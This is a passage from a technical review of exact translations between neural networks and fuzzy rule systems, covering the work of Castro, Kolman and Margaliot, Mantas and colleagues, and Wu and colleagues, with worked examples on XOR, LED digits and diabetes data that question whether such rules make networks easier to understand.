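A doctor would probably first check the direction of each input's effect, such as whether thicker clumps count as evidence of cancer. Even this can be hard if "clump thickness is greater than approximately a_1" appears in a rule that raises the score for cancer and a similar condition appears in the other rule, which lowers it. The overall effect then depends on the consequents, the weights and how close each hidden unit is to the steep part of its curve. Thicker clumps could raise the score for one patient and lower it for another, so the doctor would have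 to work through individual cases.

### Networks with two or more hidden layers

In a network with two hidden layers, each second-layer unit receives a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. The same method gives an exact rule for each second-layer unit, but the rule's conditions concern first-layer units instead of the original inputs. A typical condition would be "the output of unit 3 is greater than approximately 0.7". That output is the firing strength of another rule, so the condition means that the other rule fires to a degree greater than approximately 0.7.

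Castro and colleagues found such direct rules hard to understand. Replacing each mention of a first-layer unit with that unit's conditions states the rule in terms of the original inputs, but nests one antecedent inside another. For a network with ten inputs, three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second, each second-layer rule contains three nested antecedents of ten conditions, so the two rules have 60 conditions in total. Every further layer adds another level of nesting.

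Their remedy is to insert a layer of linear units, which output a weighted sum without passing it through a curve, between the two hidden layers. Write h_1, h_2 and h_3 for the outputs of the first hidden layer. The two units of the second layer receive

u_1 = v_11·h_1 + v_21·h_2 + v_31·h_3 + τ_1

u_2 = v_12·h_1 + v_22·h_2 + v_32·h_3 + τ_2

The network already calculates these sums. The inserted layer gives each sum its own unit, which passes the value on with a weight of 1, so the network's final output does not change.

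The deep network is now a chain of two networks with one hidden layer each. The first takes the original inputs and outputs u_1 and u_2, and the second takes u_1 and u_2 and produces the final output. Each can be translated separately:

- First system: "if x_1 is greater than approximately … ⊛ … ⊛ x_10 is greater than approximately …, then u_1 is v_11", and likewise for the other hidden units and for u_2. The biases τ_1 and τ_2 become default rules.
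- Second system: "if u_1 is greater than approximately 2.2, then y is β_1" and "if u_2 is greater than approximately 2.2, then y is β_2".

This removes the nesting. The first system has three different antecedents of ten conditions, and the second has two rules with one condition each. A network with more hidden layers gives a longer chain of systems.

Human experts reason in similar stages. A bank might use one set of rules to judge an applicant's financial risk from income and debts, and another to set an interest rate based on that risk. The second set is easy to follow because the people who use it already know what "risk" means and can check whether the first set assigns it sensibly.

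The variables u_1 and u_2 have no such meaning. Training adjusted them only to make the final output accurate, and a reader can describe u_1 only as the number that the first rule system produces. The condition "If u_1 is greater than approximately 2.2" is short, but to understand it, the reader has to go back through all the rules for u_1. If those rules happen to depend on a few related inputs, the reader may be able to give u_1 a meaningful name, but the translation does nothing to make that likely.

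There is also more than one way to choose the intermediate variables. The inserted layer could instead output the sum s = u_1 + u_2 and the difference d = u_1 − u_2. The second hidden layer can recover u_1 as (s + d)/2 and u_2 as (s − d)/2, so the network still gives the same output for every input. Its rules would then be about s and d, and other combinations would work equally well. This freedom could help someone looking for variables that correspond to familiar ideas, but the equivalence gives no reason to prefer one choice to another. In a modern deep network, the same choice would arise at many layers.

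### Later extensions of the operators

In *Extended neuro-fuzzy models of multilayer perceptrons* (2004), Zhang, Bai and Cai call their extended sigmoid network the additive-Takagi-Sugeno-type multilayer perceptron. They proved that it is equal to a fuzzy system and that it is a universal approximator. A second model combined sigmoid units with an established neuro-fuzzy design. In their simulations, both models approximated functions better than an ordinary sigmoid network. They used the equivalence mainly to design more capable networks, as Hunt and his co-authors had done for radial-basis networks. The rules of such networks are not necessarily more readable.

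*A generic fuzzy aggregation operator* (Mantas, 2008) generalised the earlier exact translations with a single operator that depends on the network's activation function, which a hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. The operator allows a choice among several standard ways of joining conditions. Mantas also used it in reverse, to insert fuzzy rules into a network, including rules with hedges, which are words such as "very" that modify a fuzzy label.

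### The same comprehension in other words

Castro and colleagues had already described exact translation as "same comprehension but with other words" before Mantas and colleagues used the phrase in 2006. Mantas and colleagues explained why exact translation doesn't make a network easier to understand by citing Zadeh's principle of incompatibility, that the complexity of a system and the precision with which people can analyse it "bear a roughly inverse relation". They concluded that anyone who wants to understand a network can either build a simpler approximation, which is easier to understand but less accurate, or describe the network exactly, as understandably as possible, and accept that the description will be as complex as the network.

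The phrase is hard to reconcile with the 1997 argument, which Castro and Benítez also wrote. If the rules are no easier to understand than the weights, then translating a network into rules cannot turn it from a black box into something people understand.

On a more generous reading, rewording the same information can make it easier to use. Multiplication is much easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones, though both represent the same numbers. It would take an experiment with readers to find out whether "greater than approximately 0.76" has a comparable advantage over a weight of 1.5, but Castro and colleagues offered worked examples instead. In the XOR example, the new thresholds are easier to relate to the inputs, but a reader still has to calculate the firing strengths to see what the network does.

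## Kolman and Margaliot's rule base with one rule per combination of hidden units

Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, gave an exact translation that joins the conditions of a rule with an ordinary "and", whereas the exact translations of 1997 and 2002 use operators that a reader first has to learn. They treat each hidden unit as either high or low and write one rule for every combination, so two hidden units give four rules and three give eight. They called the result the all-permutations fuzzy rule base. Their book *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2009) states that each such rule base computes the same function as a network and that every standard network has a rule base of this kind.

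### The equality for two hidden units

The derivation is shortest for hidden units that use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Let z_1 and z_2 be the weighted sums that reach the two units, including their biases. The network computes

y = a_0 + a_1·tanh(z_1) + a_2·tanh(z_2)

where a_1 and a_2 are the output weights and a_0 is the output bias. The four rules are:

- If z_1 is high and z_2 is high, then y is a_0 + a_1 + a_2.
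- If z_1 is high and z_2 is low, then y is a_0 + a_1 − a_2.
- If z_1 is low and z_2 is high, then y is a_0 − a_1 + a_2.
- If z_1 is low and z_2 is low, then y is a_0 − a_1 − a_2.

Each consequent adds a unit's weight if the unit is high and subtracts it if the unit is low. Let z be high to degree σ(2z) and low to degree σ(−2z), and let p = σ(2z_1) and q = σ(2z_2). Since σ(−2z) = 1 − σ(2z), the product t-norm gives firing strengths of pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). These strengths always sum to 1, so the weighted average of the consequents equals their weighted sum.

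In that sum, a_0 appears in every rule and keeps its full value. The two rules with z_1 high have a combined firing strength of p, and the two with z_1 low have 1 − p, so a_1 is multiplied by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. In the same way, a_2 is multiplied by 2q − 1. The output is therefore

a_0 + a_1·(2σ(2z_1) − 1) + a_2·(2σ(2z_2) − 1)

Because 2σ(2z) − 1 = tanh(z), this is the network's own formula. The same argument works for any number of hidden units.

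Suppose a network sets a fan's speed, in percent, from temperature t and humidity h, both measured as differences from normal, by the formula 50 + 20·tanh(t + h) + 10·tanh(t − h). The four rules have consequents of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. When t is 1 and h is 0.5, the weighted sums are 1.5 and 0.5, and the rules fire with strengths 0.696, 0.256, 0.035 and 0.013. The average of the consequents, weighted by these strengths, is 72.7 percent, which is also the network's output.

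Networks with logistic units need only a change of scale, because σ(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2. The membership function of "high" is then σ(z), and each rule's consequent is the output bias plus the sum of the output weights of the units that are "high" in that rule.

Kolman and Margaliot describe their model as a Mamdani system, in which each rule's consequent is a fuzzy set. A constant can count as a fuzzy set with a single member. With such sets, the centre of gravity is the weighted average of the constants, so the model is also a zero-order TSK system.

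### The choice of labels

The proof doesn't require the particular curves σ(2z) and σ(−2z). If μ₊ and μ₋ are the membership functions for "high" and "low", a unit contributes

a_j·(μ₊ − μ₋)/(μ₊ + μ₋)

to the weighted average, and this fraction only has to equal the unit's response. Al-Janabi and Alwan (2017), in *Soft Mathematical System to Solve Black Box Problem*, restate the definition of the rule base and list several suitable pairs:

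| Labels | Membership functions | Response of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than k, smaller than k | σ(α(z − k)) and σ(−α(z − k)) | tanh(α(z − k)/2) |
| About k_1, about k_2 | exp(−(z − k_1)²/(2s²)) and exp(−(z − k_2)²/(2s²)) | tanh(az − b), with a = (k_1 − k_2)/(2s²) and b = (k_1² − k_2²)/(4s²) |
| Positive, negative | Straight lines between −Δ and Δ | z/Δ, held at −1 and 1 outside that range |

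The logistic pair with α = 2 and k = 0 gives the curves in the proof above. (Al-Janabi and Alwan swap its two labels.) Gaussians centred at 1 and −1 with s = 1 also give tanh(z), as do Gaussians centred at 4 and −4 with s = 2. The same hidden unit can therefore be labelled "larger than 0", "about 1" or "about 4" in three exactly equivalent rule bases, and the network provides no basis for choosing among them.

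Some of these labels are badly misleading. In an example by Al-Janabi and Alwan, the rules ask whether x_1 is larger or smaller than 5 and whether x_2 is about 1 or about 7, and the four consequents are −4, 0, 2 and 6. With s = 0.2 for the two Gaussians, the equivalent formula is

y = 1 + 2·tanh((x_1 − 5)/2) + 3·tanh(75(x_2 − 4))

At x_2 = 4.1, the input is "about 7" only to degree e^(−105), practically zero, but it is "about 1" to the even smaller degree e^(−120). The rules for "about 7" therefore receive nearly all the weight, and the system responds as if x_2 were 7. The labels "larger than 4" and "smaller than 4" describe this behaviour correctly. The logistic labels are safer because their two degrees always sum to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

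### The cost of an ordinary "and"

A network with m hidden units needs 2^m rules, so six units give 64 rules and twenty give 1,048,576. The 1997 translation gives one rule per unit. Mantas and colleagues objected that so many rules make Kolman and Margaliot's system very complex.

 

The m + 1 constants a_0, …, a_m determine the consequents of all 2^m rules, so the rule base is highly redundant. An additive fuzzy system can compute exactly the same function with two rules per unit, "if z_j is high, then add a_j" and "if z_j is low, then subtract a_j", plus a default rule for a_0. For twenty units, that is 41 rules instead of about a million.

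The short version is possible because the conditions joined by "and" affect the consequent independently. Moving a unit from low to high always changes the consequent by 2a_j, whatever the other units do. In the longer rule base, each consequent already contains the total for its combination, so the reader has less arithmetic to do.

In the all-permutations rules, each condition concerns a whole weighted sum, as in the 1997 rules before interactive-or split the sum into separate conditions on the inputs. The "and" in the all-permutations rules does not split the sum this way.

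A reader can understand an output from one rule only if that rule dominates the weighted average. If every weighted sum is 2 or −2, each hidden unit is high or low to degree 0.98, and the best-matching rule has 90 percent of the total firing strength in a network with six hidden units and 70 percent in one with twenty. If the sums are 1 or −1, those shares drop to 47 percent and 8 percent respectively, and the output combines many rules.

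### The XOR network as four rules

The XOR network from the 2002 revision shows how combinations can help a reader. With the biases and output weights used earlier to complete it, both hidden units respond to roughly the sum x_1 + x_2. The first is high when the sum is above about 1.5, and the second when it is above about 0.5. The all-permutations rules are:

- If the sum is below 1.5 and below 0.5, then y is 0.2.
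- If the sum is below 1.5 and above 0.5, then y is 2.2.
- If the sum is above 1.5 and above 0.5, then y is −1.0.
- If the sum is above 1.5 and below 0.5, then y is −3.0.

No number satisfies both conditions of the last rule, but it still fires to degree 0.09 when both inputs are 0 because the grades change gradually. Deleting the rule raises the output for those inputs from 0.00 to 0.31. The output becomes 1.10 when exactly one input is 1 and −0.01 when both are. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1, the three remaining rules still solve XOR.

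Those rules amount to "the output is high if the sum is between 0.5 and 1.5, and low otherwise". Neither rule in the 2002 translation contains this description. The combinations and their consequents came from the equivalence. Deleting the impossible rule made the list clearer, but the list is no longer exact. The conditions are readable only because both units happen to depend on the same simple sum.

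Larger networks have many impossible combinations too. With two inputs, each hidden unit divides the plane along a line, and m lines create at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. Six units therefore create at most 22 regions, while the rule base has 64 rules. Twenty units create at most 211 regions, while the rule base has 1,048,576 rules. Far fewer combinations may be impossible when there are many inputs. With ten inputs, twenty units can create 616,666 regions.

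### Shortening the rule base

Kolman and Margaliot's 2009 book has a chapter on simplifying the rules, between the chapters on the equivalence and on knowledge extraction. A few simplifications keep the rule base exactly equal to the network. For example, if a_j is 0, removing unit j halves the number of rules without changing the output, and two units with identical weighted sums can be merged into one. Trained networks rarely meet such conditions, so a large reduction usually requires approximation.

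The mathematics of the rule base limits how much each kind of approximation can change the output:

| Change | Benefit | Largest change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unit j | Half as many rules | \|a_j\| |
| Delete rules with a combined firing strength of D | Fewer rules | D times the range of the consequents |
| Drop input x_i, with weight w, from z_j | Shorter conditions | \|a_j·w·x_i\| |
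| Use only the rule that fires most strongly | No averaging | \|a_1\| + … + \|a_m\| |

If ten of twenty hidden units have output weights of 0.01, removing them changes the output by at most 0.1 and cuts the number of rules by 99.9 percent, to 1,024, which is still far too many to read.

Deleting rules that fire weakly on the training data is riskier than the table suggests, because D depends on the input and a rule that never fires on the training examples may dominate for an unusual new case. Using only the strongest rule turns every gradual change in the output into a jump, though in a classification problem this matters only if it changes which class has the highest score. In the XOR example, all four answers are still correct when only the strongest rule is used.

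### Reading digits from an LED display

In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base* (2007), Kolman and Margaliot applied the equivalence to a network that recognises digits on an LED display. They concluded that the method gives "a symbolic and comprehensible description" of what the network learned. They had presented the work in a 2005 conference paper with the same title.

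The task suits a demonstration because people already know what the digits look like and can check the rules. Each digit on such a display is made up of as many as seven lit segments, but the top, middle, upper left, upper right and lower left segments are enough to tell all ten digits apart. A network could have one hidden unit for each of these five segments, high if the segment is lit and low if it is dark. One of its 32 rules would begin "if the middle segment is dark and the other four are lit", which describes a 0.

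Each rule has ten consequents, one score per digit. If a digit gains a point for every segment that matches its shape and loses one for every segment that does not, the correct digit scores 5 and the others at most 3. Ten of the 32 rules describe real digits. The other 22 describe patterns that a working display never shows, and deleting them would leave a list that anyone could check.

Training does not normally produce one hidden unit per segment. A unit may respond to a weighted sum of all seven segments, and then "z_1 is high" has no obvious meaning until someone works out which digits make it high. The equivalence guarantees a rule for every combination of such units, but the rules may be numerous and their conditions unfamiliar. Describing the network briefly in terms of segments therefore requires simplifying both the rules and the weighted sums.

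### Designing networks from rules

The 2005 paper also uses the equivalence in reverse, to put existing knowledge into a network. An engineer who writes the four fan rules with consequents of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent can calculate a_0 = 50, a_1 = 20 and a_2 = 10 and build the network without training it.

This works only if the consequents fit the pattern of matching signs. If the engineer wanted 30 percent instead of 20 in the last rule, moving the second unit from high to low would lower the speed by 20 points when the first unit is high and by 10 when it is low. No choice of a_0, a_1 and a_2 allows that, so the network would need another hidden unit.

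Al-Janabi and Alwan's application to DNA data has the same restriction. They generated 39 classification rules from 2,000 samples with 17 predictors, then wrote formulas to model them. One formula contains three tanh terms, so its all-permutations rule base has eight rules. The equivalence applies to those eight rules, not to the original 39.

In *A New Approach to Knowledge-Based Design of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Kolman and Margaliot (2008) designed recurrent networks, which can process sequences because they feed their outputs back in at the next step. In their direct method, the designer writes a set of rules for each part of the network and converts each set into a subnetwork. In their modular method, the designer builds simple parts such as counters and comparators, verifies each one, and then combines them. The resulting networks recognised formal languages, which are sets of strings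 defined by exact rules, including some nonregular languages, which no machine with a finite number of states can recognise.

### Recurrent networks and support vector machines

Kolman and Margaliot (2009), in *Extracting symbolic knowledge from recurrent neural networks*, worked in the opposite direction, extracting rules from a recurrent network trained to recognise a formal language. The high-low combinations suit this task. If three hidden units always stay close to their extremes, their eight combinations behave like the states of a simple machine, and each rule gives the next state. The paper calls fuzzy rule systems white boxes because they process information in an easily understood form, which is again the second premise of the 1997 argument.

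In *Knowledge extraction from a class of support vector machines*, Duenyas and Margaliot (2011) extended the equivalence to certain support vector machines, which classify an input by comparing it with selected training examples called support vectors. They gave two simple examples. In a longer treatment, *Knowledge extraction from support vector machines* (2015), they describe the fact that the number of rules depends on the number of support vectors as an important advantage. One common type of support vector machine adds up a tanh term for each support vector, so it has the same formula as a network with one hidden unit per support vector. Its all-permutations rule base doubles in size with each additional support vector, so ten support vectors give 1,024 rules.

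## The two-rule translation of 2006 and the standard fuzzy rules of 2008

Kolman and Margaliot's rule base doubles in size with each hidden unit. In 2006, Mantas and colleagues published an exact translation with only two rules, however many units the network has. It applies to networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Such a network computes a score

h(x) = v_1·σ(z_1) + … + v_m·σ(z_m) + b

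where z_j is hidden unit j's weighted sum, v_j its output weight and b the output bias. The network assigns the input to class 1 if the score is at least 0, and to class −1 otherwise.

### Exact equivalence for free

Mantas and colleagues first prove that the network is equivalent to two rules:

- If h(x) is positive, then the class is 1.
- If h(x) is not positive, then the class is −1.

"Positive" is an ordinary set here, with no degrees between 0 and 1. One rule therefore fires fully and the other not at all, and the weighted average is the consequent of the rule that fires. (A score of exactly 0 needs separate treatment, because the network puts it in class 1.)

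To check either condition, a reader has to calculate h(x), which means running the network. The paper acknowledges that these rules do not make the network any easier to interpret. The theorem would also hold if h were something other than a neural network, such as a polynomial or a score that a panel of doctors had agreed on.

Watkins's two rules do the same for a network with a numerical output. Bede, Kosheleva and Kreinovich extend this construction to networks of any depth in *For Which Activation Functions, Any Neural Network Is Equivalent to a Takagi-Sugeno...* If every unit's output is bounded, two rules with constant consequents are enough. Many current networks use the unbounded function max(0, z), known as ReLU. For these networks, 3n + 3 rules with linear consequents are enough, where n is the number of inputs. A network with ten inputs can therefore be translated into 33 rules,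 whether it has twenty units or a billion. As in Watkins's system, the membership functions are built from the network's own output. Bede and colleagues present such translations only as a possible first step towards an explanation.

An equivalence can also be a reason to doubt that the fuzzy version adds anything. In *On the usefulness of fuzzy SVMs and the extraction of fuzzy rules from SVMs*, Moewes and Kruse (2011) showed that a "fuzzy" support vector machine (SVM) is identical to a special type of ordinary SVM. They questioned the usefulness of both fuzzy SVMs and the extraction of fuzzy rules from ordinary ones.

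Mantas and colleagues judge comprehensibility by counting rules and the conditions in each rule. By that measure, the two rules that explain nothing are the best in their paper, since each has only one condition. The rules they recommend have one condition for each hidden unit and another for the output bias.

### From the score to similarities

The first step from the trivial rules to more informative ones is to replace the sharp set "positive" with a steep sigmoid curve, σ(k·h). The two rules then fire with strengths σ(k·h) and σ(−k·h), and the weighted average of their consequents is tanh(k·h/2). This approaches the network's answer of 1 or −1 as k grows, so the equivalence is stated for the limit of infinite k. In practice k is set to 50, because a computer rounds the values of a much steeper curve to exactly 0 or 1.

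The limit is unnecessary if only the class matters, because tanh(k·h/2) has the same sign as h for every positive k. With k = 50 and h = 0.02, the rules output 0.46 instead of 1, but the sign still gives the right class.

The next step splits k·h into a sum of k·b and one term k·v_j·σ(z_j) for each hidden unit. Interactive-or can then combine one condition per term into exactly σ(k·h). The second rule negates every condition in the first, so it always fires at 1 minus the first rule's strength and adds no information.

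Finally, they restate each condition as a comparison between the input and the unit's weights. With each hidden bias treated as the weight on a constant input of 1, they divide the whole list of inputs by its length. The weighted sum is then

z_j = ‖w_j‖·cos(α_j)

where ‖w_j‖ is the length of the weight vector w_j and α_j is the angle between it and the input. The cosine is a common measure of similarity in information retrieval. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each condition now concerns how similar the input is to one weight vector, which the authors treat as a prototype of a class.

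This step works only for networks trained on inputs rescaled in this way, and the rescaling makes individual readings harder to interpret. Suppose a patient's blood glucose is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network receives a glucose value of 0.45 if the seven other measurements are all 0, but 0.29 if they are all 0.5.

### Words that depend on the operator

The membership function for the similarity s between the input and the weight vector w_j is σ(k·v_j·σ(‖w_j‖·s)). If v_j is positive, the degree of membership always lies between 0.5 and 1, so the condition is never false, even for an input that points directly away from w_j. If v_j is negative, the degree stays below 0.5 and the condition is never true.

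Ordinary words such as "larger" would mislead for such sets, so Mantas and colleagues introduce "largerOR" for positive output weights and "smallerAND" for negative ones. They specify that these words are valid only when interactive-or joins the conditions. Under interactive-or, 0.5 is neutral, so a fully satisfied "smallerAND" condition has no effect on the rule. Under the product, two such conditions would limit the rule's strength to 0.25.

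The capitalised AND and OR in the rules are also misleading, because both stand for the same operation, interactive-or. So does a third symbol, which balances the OR conditions against the AND conditions. The name depends only on whether the degrees are above or below 0.5.

Each label also includes a threshold, the point where a condition with a positive output weight reaches degree 0.75. This threshold depends on k, which the user chooses. In the diabetes network below, raising k from 50 to 500 would move one threshold from −0.20 to about −0.30 without changing any classification.

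### The XOR example

For XOR, Mantas and colleagues code the inputs as −1 and 1, so the class should be 1 when x_1 and x_2 have opposite signs. Their network has two hidden units and gives this rule for class 1:

If the similarity to w_2 is approximately largerOR than −0.06, balanced against (the similarity to w_1 is approximately smallerAND than −0.06 AND −0.5 is approximately larger than 0), then the class is 1.

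The last condition comes from the output bias. It is false for every input, so under an ordinary "and" the rule could never fire. Under interactive-or, the first condition can outweigh it. When x_1 is −1 and x_2 is 1, the first condition has a degree of truth about 2 × 10^−22 below 1, while the bias condition has a degree of about 10^−11. The first is closer to its extreme, so it outweighs the bias condition. A reader who rounds the two degrees to 1 and 0 cannot compute this result, because interactive-or is undefined for that pair.

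The paper interprets the rule as "the input is similar to w_2 and not similar to w_1". The two weight vectors differ only in their third components, which multiply the constant 1. This difference decides the class only when the terms from the first two components cancel out, which happens when x_2 is the negative of x_1. The paper concludes that the output is −1 except when x_1 is approximately −x_2.

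This is a correct and simple description of the network, but the decisive step was comparing the weights. The word "similar" would not have led a reader there. For example, take w_1 = (40, 40, −21.2) and w_2 = (40, 40, 21.2), which fit the authors' description and have the right length, about 60.4:

| x_1, x_2 | Similarity to w_1 | Similarity to w_2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.56 | 0.97 | −1 |
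| 1, −1 or −1, 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | −0.97 | −0.56 | −1 |

The input (1, 1) is almost parallel to w_2 but belongs to the other class, while the inputs in class 1 are nearly at right angles to their supposed prototype. A hidden unit with a weight vector this long responds almost fully to any cosine above about 0.1, so "similar" means "on the same side of a dividing line". The rule makes sense once a reader knows this, but "prototype" suggests closeness, which the network barely uses.

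### The diabetes example

The second example uses the Pima dataset, in which the task is to tell whether a person has diabetes from eight measurements. Mantas and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units on 576 people and tested it on another 192. It classified 77.60 percent of the training cases and 80.21 percent of the test cases correctly. The rule for diabetes is:

If the similarity to w_1 is approximately largerOR than −0.2, balanced against (the similarity to w_2 is approximately smallerAND than −0.18 AND −0.5 is approximately larger than 0), then the person has diabetes.

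The bias again makes "no diabetes" the default. The authors take w_1 as the prototype of a person with diabetes and w_2 as the prototype of a person without it. To find out what the prototypes mean, they look for weights that are large and differ between the two vectors:

| Vector | Weights they single out | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| w_1 (diabetes) | Glucose 12.8, body mass index 9.3, diabetes pedigree 5.8 | High glucose, high body mass index, strong family history |
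| w_2 (no diabetes) | Insulin 6, age −22.6 | High insulin, low age |

They call this knowledge "intuitively correct", and most of it is. Doctors diagnose diabetes by high glucose, and weight, age and family history are known risk factors. High insulin is a less obvious sign of health. People in the early stages of type 2 diabetes often have high insulin levels because their bodies respond poorly to insulin.

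Neither rule contains any of these measurements. All the medical content came from reading the weights by hand, which anyone with the network could have done without translating it into rules. The rules show which weight vector supports which class, but the signs of the two output weights also show this.

Reading the weights this way also leaves out a lot. The vector w_1 has length 22.3, and the three weights in the table account for only 57 percent of its squared length. At least one of the other six weights (for five measurements and the bias) must therefore be about 6 or more in size, which is larger than the weight for pedigree. A change in that weight's input would affect the unit's response more than an equal change in pedigree, but the medical summary omits that input.

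The largest component by far of w_2, the prototype for "no diabetes", is an age of −22.6, but the network's inputs are never negative. Every patient is therefore at an angle of at least 67 degrees to w_2 (a cosine of at most about 0.38). It is reasonable to read the negative age as meaning that low age counts against diabetes, but w_2 fails as a description of a typical healthy patient, much as the iris rule failed with its sepal width of 137.5 centimetres.

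The thresholds are unreliable too. Working backwards from the numbers in the rules, the score is approximately

h = 1.975·σ(22.3·s_1) − 1.9·σ(24.48·s_2) − 0.5

where s_1 and s_2 are the similarities to w_1 and w_2. An input with s_1 = −0.15 and s_2 = −0.5 is on the right side of both thresholds in the rule for diabetes, but its score is about −0.43, so the network answers "no diabetes". A more accurate summary is that the network predicts diabetes when s_1 is above about −0.05 and s_2 is below about 0.05. This sentence is shorter than the fuzzy rule and needs no special operator.

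Mantas and colleagues describe their rules as highly understandable, but they did not test whether readers understood them. Their examples show that a person can understand a network with two hidden units after examining its weights, not that the fuzzy rules were responsible for that understanding.

### Ordinary rules about the original inputs

Two years later, Mantas and Puche (2008), in *Artificial Neural Networks are Zero-Order TSK Fuzzy Systems*, proved an equivalence that doesn't need special operators or similarities. It uses standard fuzzy rules, which join conditions with the product, have constants as consequents and take the same inputs as the network. The result covers multilayer networks, and Mantas and Puche present it as a way to understand what a network has learned and to simplify the network.

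It may seem surprising that such rules exist, since a sigmoid unit cannot be written as a product with one factor per input. One can see how they are possible, without following the 2008 proof, by looking again at the formula for interactive-or:

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This is a weighted average. The first of two rules fires at pq and has the consequent 1, while the second fires at (1 − p)(1 − q) and has the consequent 0. One rule that uses interactive-or can therefore be replaced by two that use the product. For the humidifier unit 60·σ(2t − h), in which t is temperature and h is humidity, the rules are:

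- If the temperature is high and the humidity is low, then the output is 60 percent.
- If the temperature is low and the humidity is high, then the output is 0.

The temperature is high to degree σ(2t) and low to degree σ(−2t), while the humidity is high to degree σ(h) and low to degree σ(−h). When t and h are both 1, the rules fire at 0.237 and 0.087, and the weighted average is 43.9 percent, the same as in the 1997 version. The division in the weighted average replaces the unfamiliar operator that the earlier version required.

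The same idea can translate a whole network if it is combined with Kolman and Margaliot's high-low combinations. Their fan controller, 50 + 20·tanh(t + h) + 10·tanh(t − h), had four rules about the sums t + h and t − h. Splitting those sums gives each rule two S-shaped curves for temperature and two for humidity. Two rising curves multiply to another rising curve ("high"), and two falling curves to a falling one ("low"). A rising and a falling curve multiply to a hump centred on 0 ("about normal"). The rules become:

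- If the temperature is high and the humidity is about normal, then the fan speed is 80 percent.
- If the temperature is about normal and the humidity is high, then the fan speed is 60 percent.
- If the temperature is about normal and the humidity is low, then the fan speed is 40 percent.
- If the temperature is low and the humidity is about normal, then the fan speed is 20 percent.

When t is 1 and h is 0.5, these rules give 72.7 percent, the same as the network. They use ordinary words and an ordinary "and", and each condition concerns a single input. On a day that is equally hot and humid, the first two rules each have one condition that fits and one that does not. A reader might guess a speed halfway between 80 and 60, which matches the network's output of 70 when t and h are both 2.

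This is the most readable exact translation of a sigmoid network so far, but its readability depends on the network being small. A network with m hidden units still gives 2^m rules, and each rule combines the curves from all the units in its own way, so the number of fuzzy sets grows too. With six hidden units and ten inputs, there are 64 rules and up to 640 different sets. Each set is still a rising curve, a falling curve or a single hump, so a reader can always label it, but many of the labels will be nearly the same. Hidden biases also add a constant weight to each rule, which the verbal labels leave out.

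A fuzzy set can also be so flat that its label has little meaning. In the iris example, a sepal 3 centimetres wide satisfies the condition on sepal width to degree 0.488 in one rule of the pair and 0.512 in the other. The two degrees nearly cancel in the weighted average, so an engineer can drop the condition from both rules. Dropping it is equivalent to deleting the connection from sepal width to the hidden unit, and changes the unit's response to this flower by at most 0.012.

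This shows how removing conditions from fuzzy rules can simplify a network, which Mantas and Puche give as the second advantage of their equivalence. The rules make it clear that a condition with nearly the same degree everywhere contributes nothing. But an engineer could find the same connection to remove by multiplying each weight by the range of its input, without writing any rules.

ReLU networks need a different proof because their units do not produce S-shaped curves. *On equivalence between Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy systems with triangular membership functions and ReLU networks* (2025) proves equivalence in two or more dimensions, again with constant consequents. Its fuzzy sets are tetrahedral, so each one covers a region defined by several inputs together, and a label such as "high temperature" no longer fits. A reader could still examine the few rules that apply near one input.

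## Extensions to mixtures of experts and deep networks

Most of the translations so far cover networks with one hidden layer. Wu and colleagues (preprint 2019, journal version 2020) also compared TSK systems with several other machine-learning methods in their survey. Other researchers have since translated deep networks into formulas of fuzzy logic. Attention, which lets a language model draw on earlier words, can also be interpreted in fuzzy terms. This interpretation follows from Jang and Sun's 1993 result for radial-basis networks.

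### Rules as a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts combines several models, each of which handles part of a problem. A gate gives expert k a score g_k(x) for the input x, and the output is a weighted average of the experts' predictions:

y(x) = p_1(x)·y_1(x) + … + p_K(x)·y_K(x), with p_k(x) = exp(g_k(x)) / [exp(g_1(x)) + … + exp(g_K(x))]

The formula for p_k is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

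In a TSK system with Gaussian sets and the product t-norm, the firing strength of rule k is also an exponential:

f_k(x) = exp(−(x_1 − c_k1)²/s_k1² − … − (x_d − c_kd)²/s_kd²)

If the gate's score g_k is the exponent in this formula, then exp(g_k) equals f_k, and p_k is rule k's share of the total firing strength. Wu and colleagues therefore state that the two systems give the same output if the fuzzy system uses Gaussian sets and the product t-norm, the gate uses this score, and each expert computes the same formula as the matching consequent.

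Many mixtures have a simpler gate, whose scores are weighted sums of the inputs, and this gate can also be written as fuzzy rules. When all rules have the same width for a given input x_i, the x_i² term is the same in every exponent and cancels in the softmax, leaving a weighted sum. But, as with the labels in Kolman and Margaliot's rules, many different choices of fuzzy sets match the same trained gate exactly.

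The experts can also be large networks, as they are in many language models. Each expert's equivalent rule then has a whole network as its consequent, so translating the system into rules explains at most how it chooses among its experts.

Wu and colleagues found a similar link to decision trees. If a regression tree's yes-or-no tests become fuzzy, so that an input partly follows several branches, the tree is a zero-order TSK system with one rule per leaf.

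### Better training as the aim

Wu and colleagues mainly want to use these equivalences to find better ways to train fuzzy systems. For example, dropout randomly switches off a neural network's hidden units during training so that the network performs better on new data. This inspired their DropRule, which randomly leaves out rules. Decision trees can also supply an initial set of rules, each often with fewer conditions than there are inputs.

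The mixture of experts suggests a different error to minimise. TSK systems usually learn by reducing the error of the combined output:

E_1 = Σ_n (y_n − Σ_k p_k(x_n)·y_k(x_n))²

As Murray-Smith found, the consequents then need not make sense individually. The original work on mixtures of experts instead compared each expert with the data separately:

E_2 = Σ_n Σ_k p_k(x_n)·(y_n − y_k(x_n))²

Wu and colleagues propose minimising E_1 + λE_2, where λ sets the balance between cooperation and competition. In the earlier radial-basis network with centres at 0 and 0.5, setting λ to 0.1 changes the consequents from −8.6 and 15.6 to 1.7 and 5.3. These are close to the data values of 2 and 5, but the network then outputs 3.3 and 3.7 at the two points.

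Yen and colleagues had already tried such a combination to make rules more interpretable. For N training examples and L rules, their algorithms need an NL × NL matrix, which has 40 billion entries for 10,000 examples and 20 rules.
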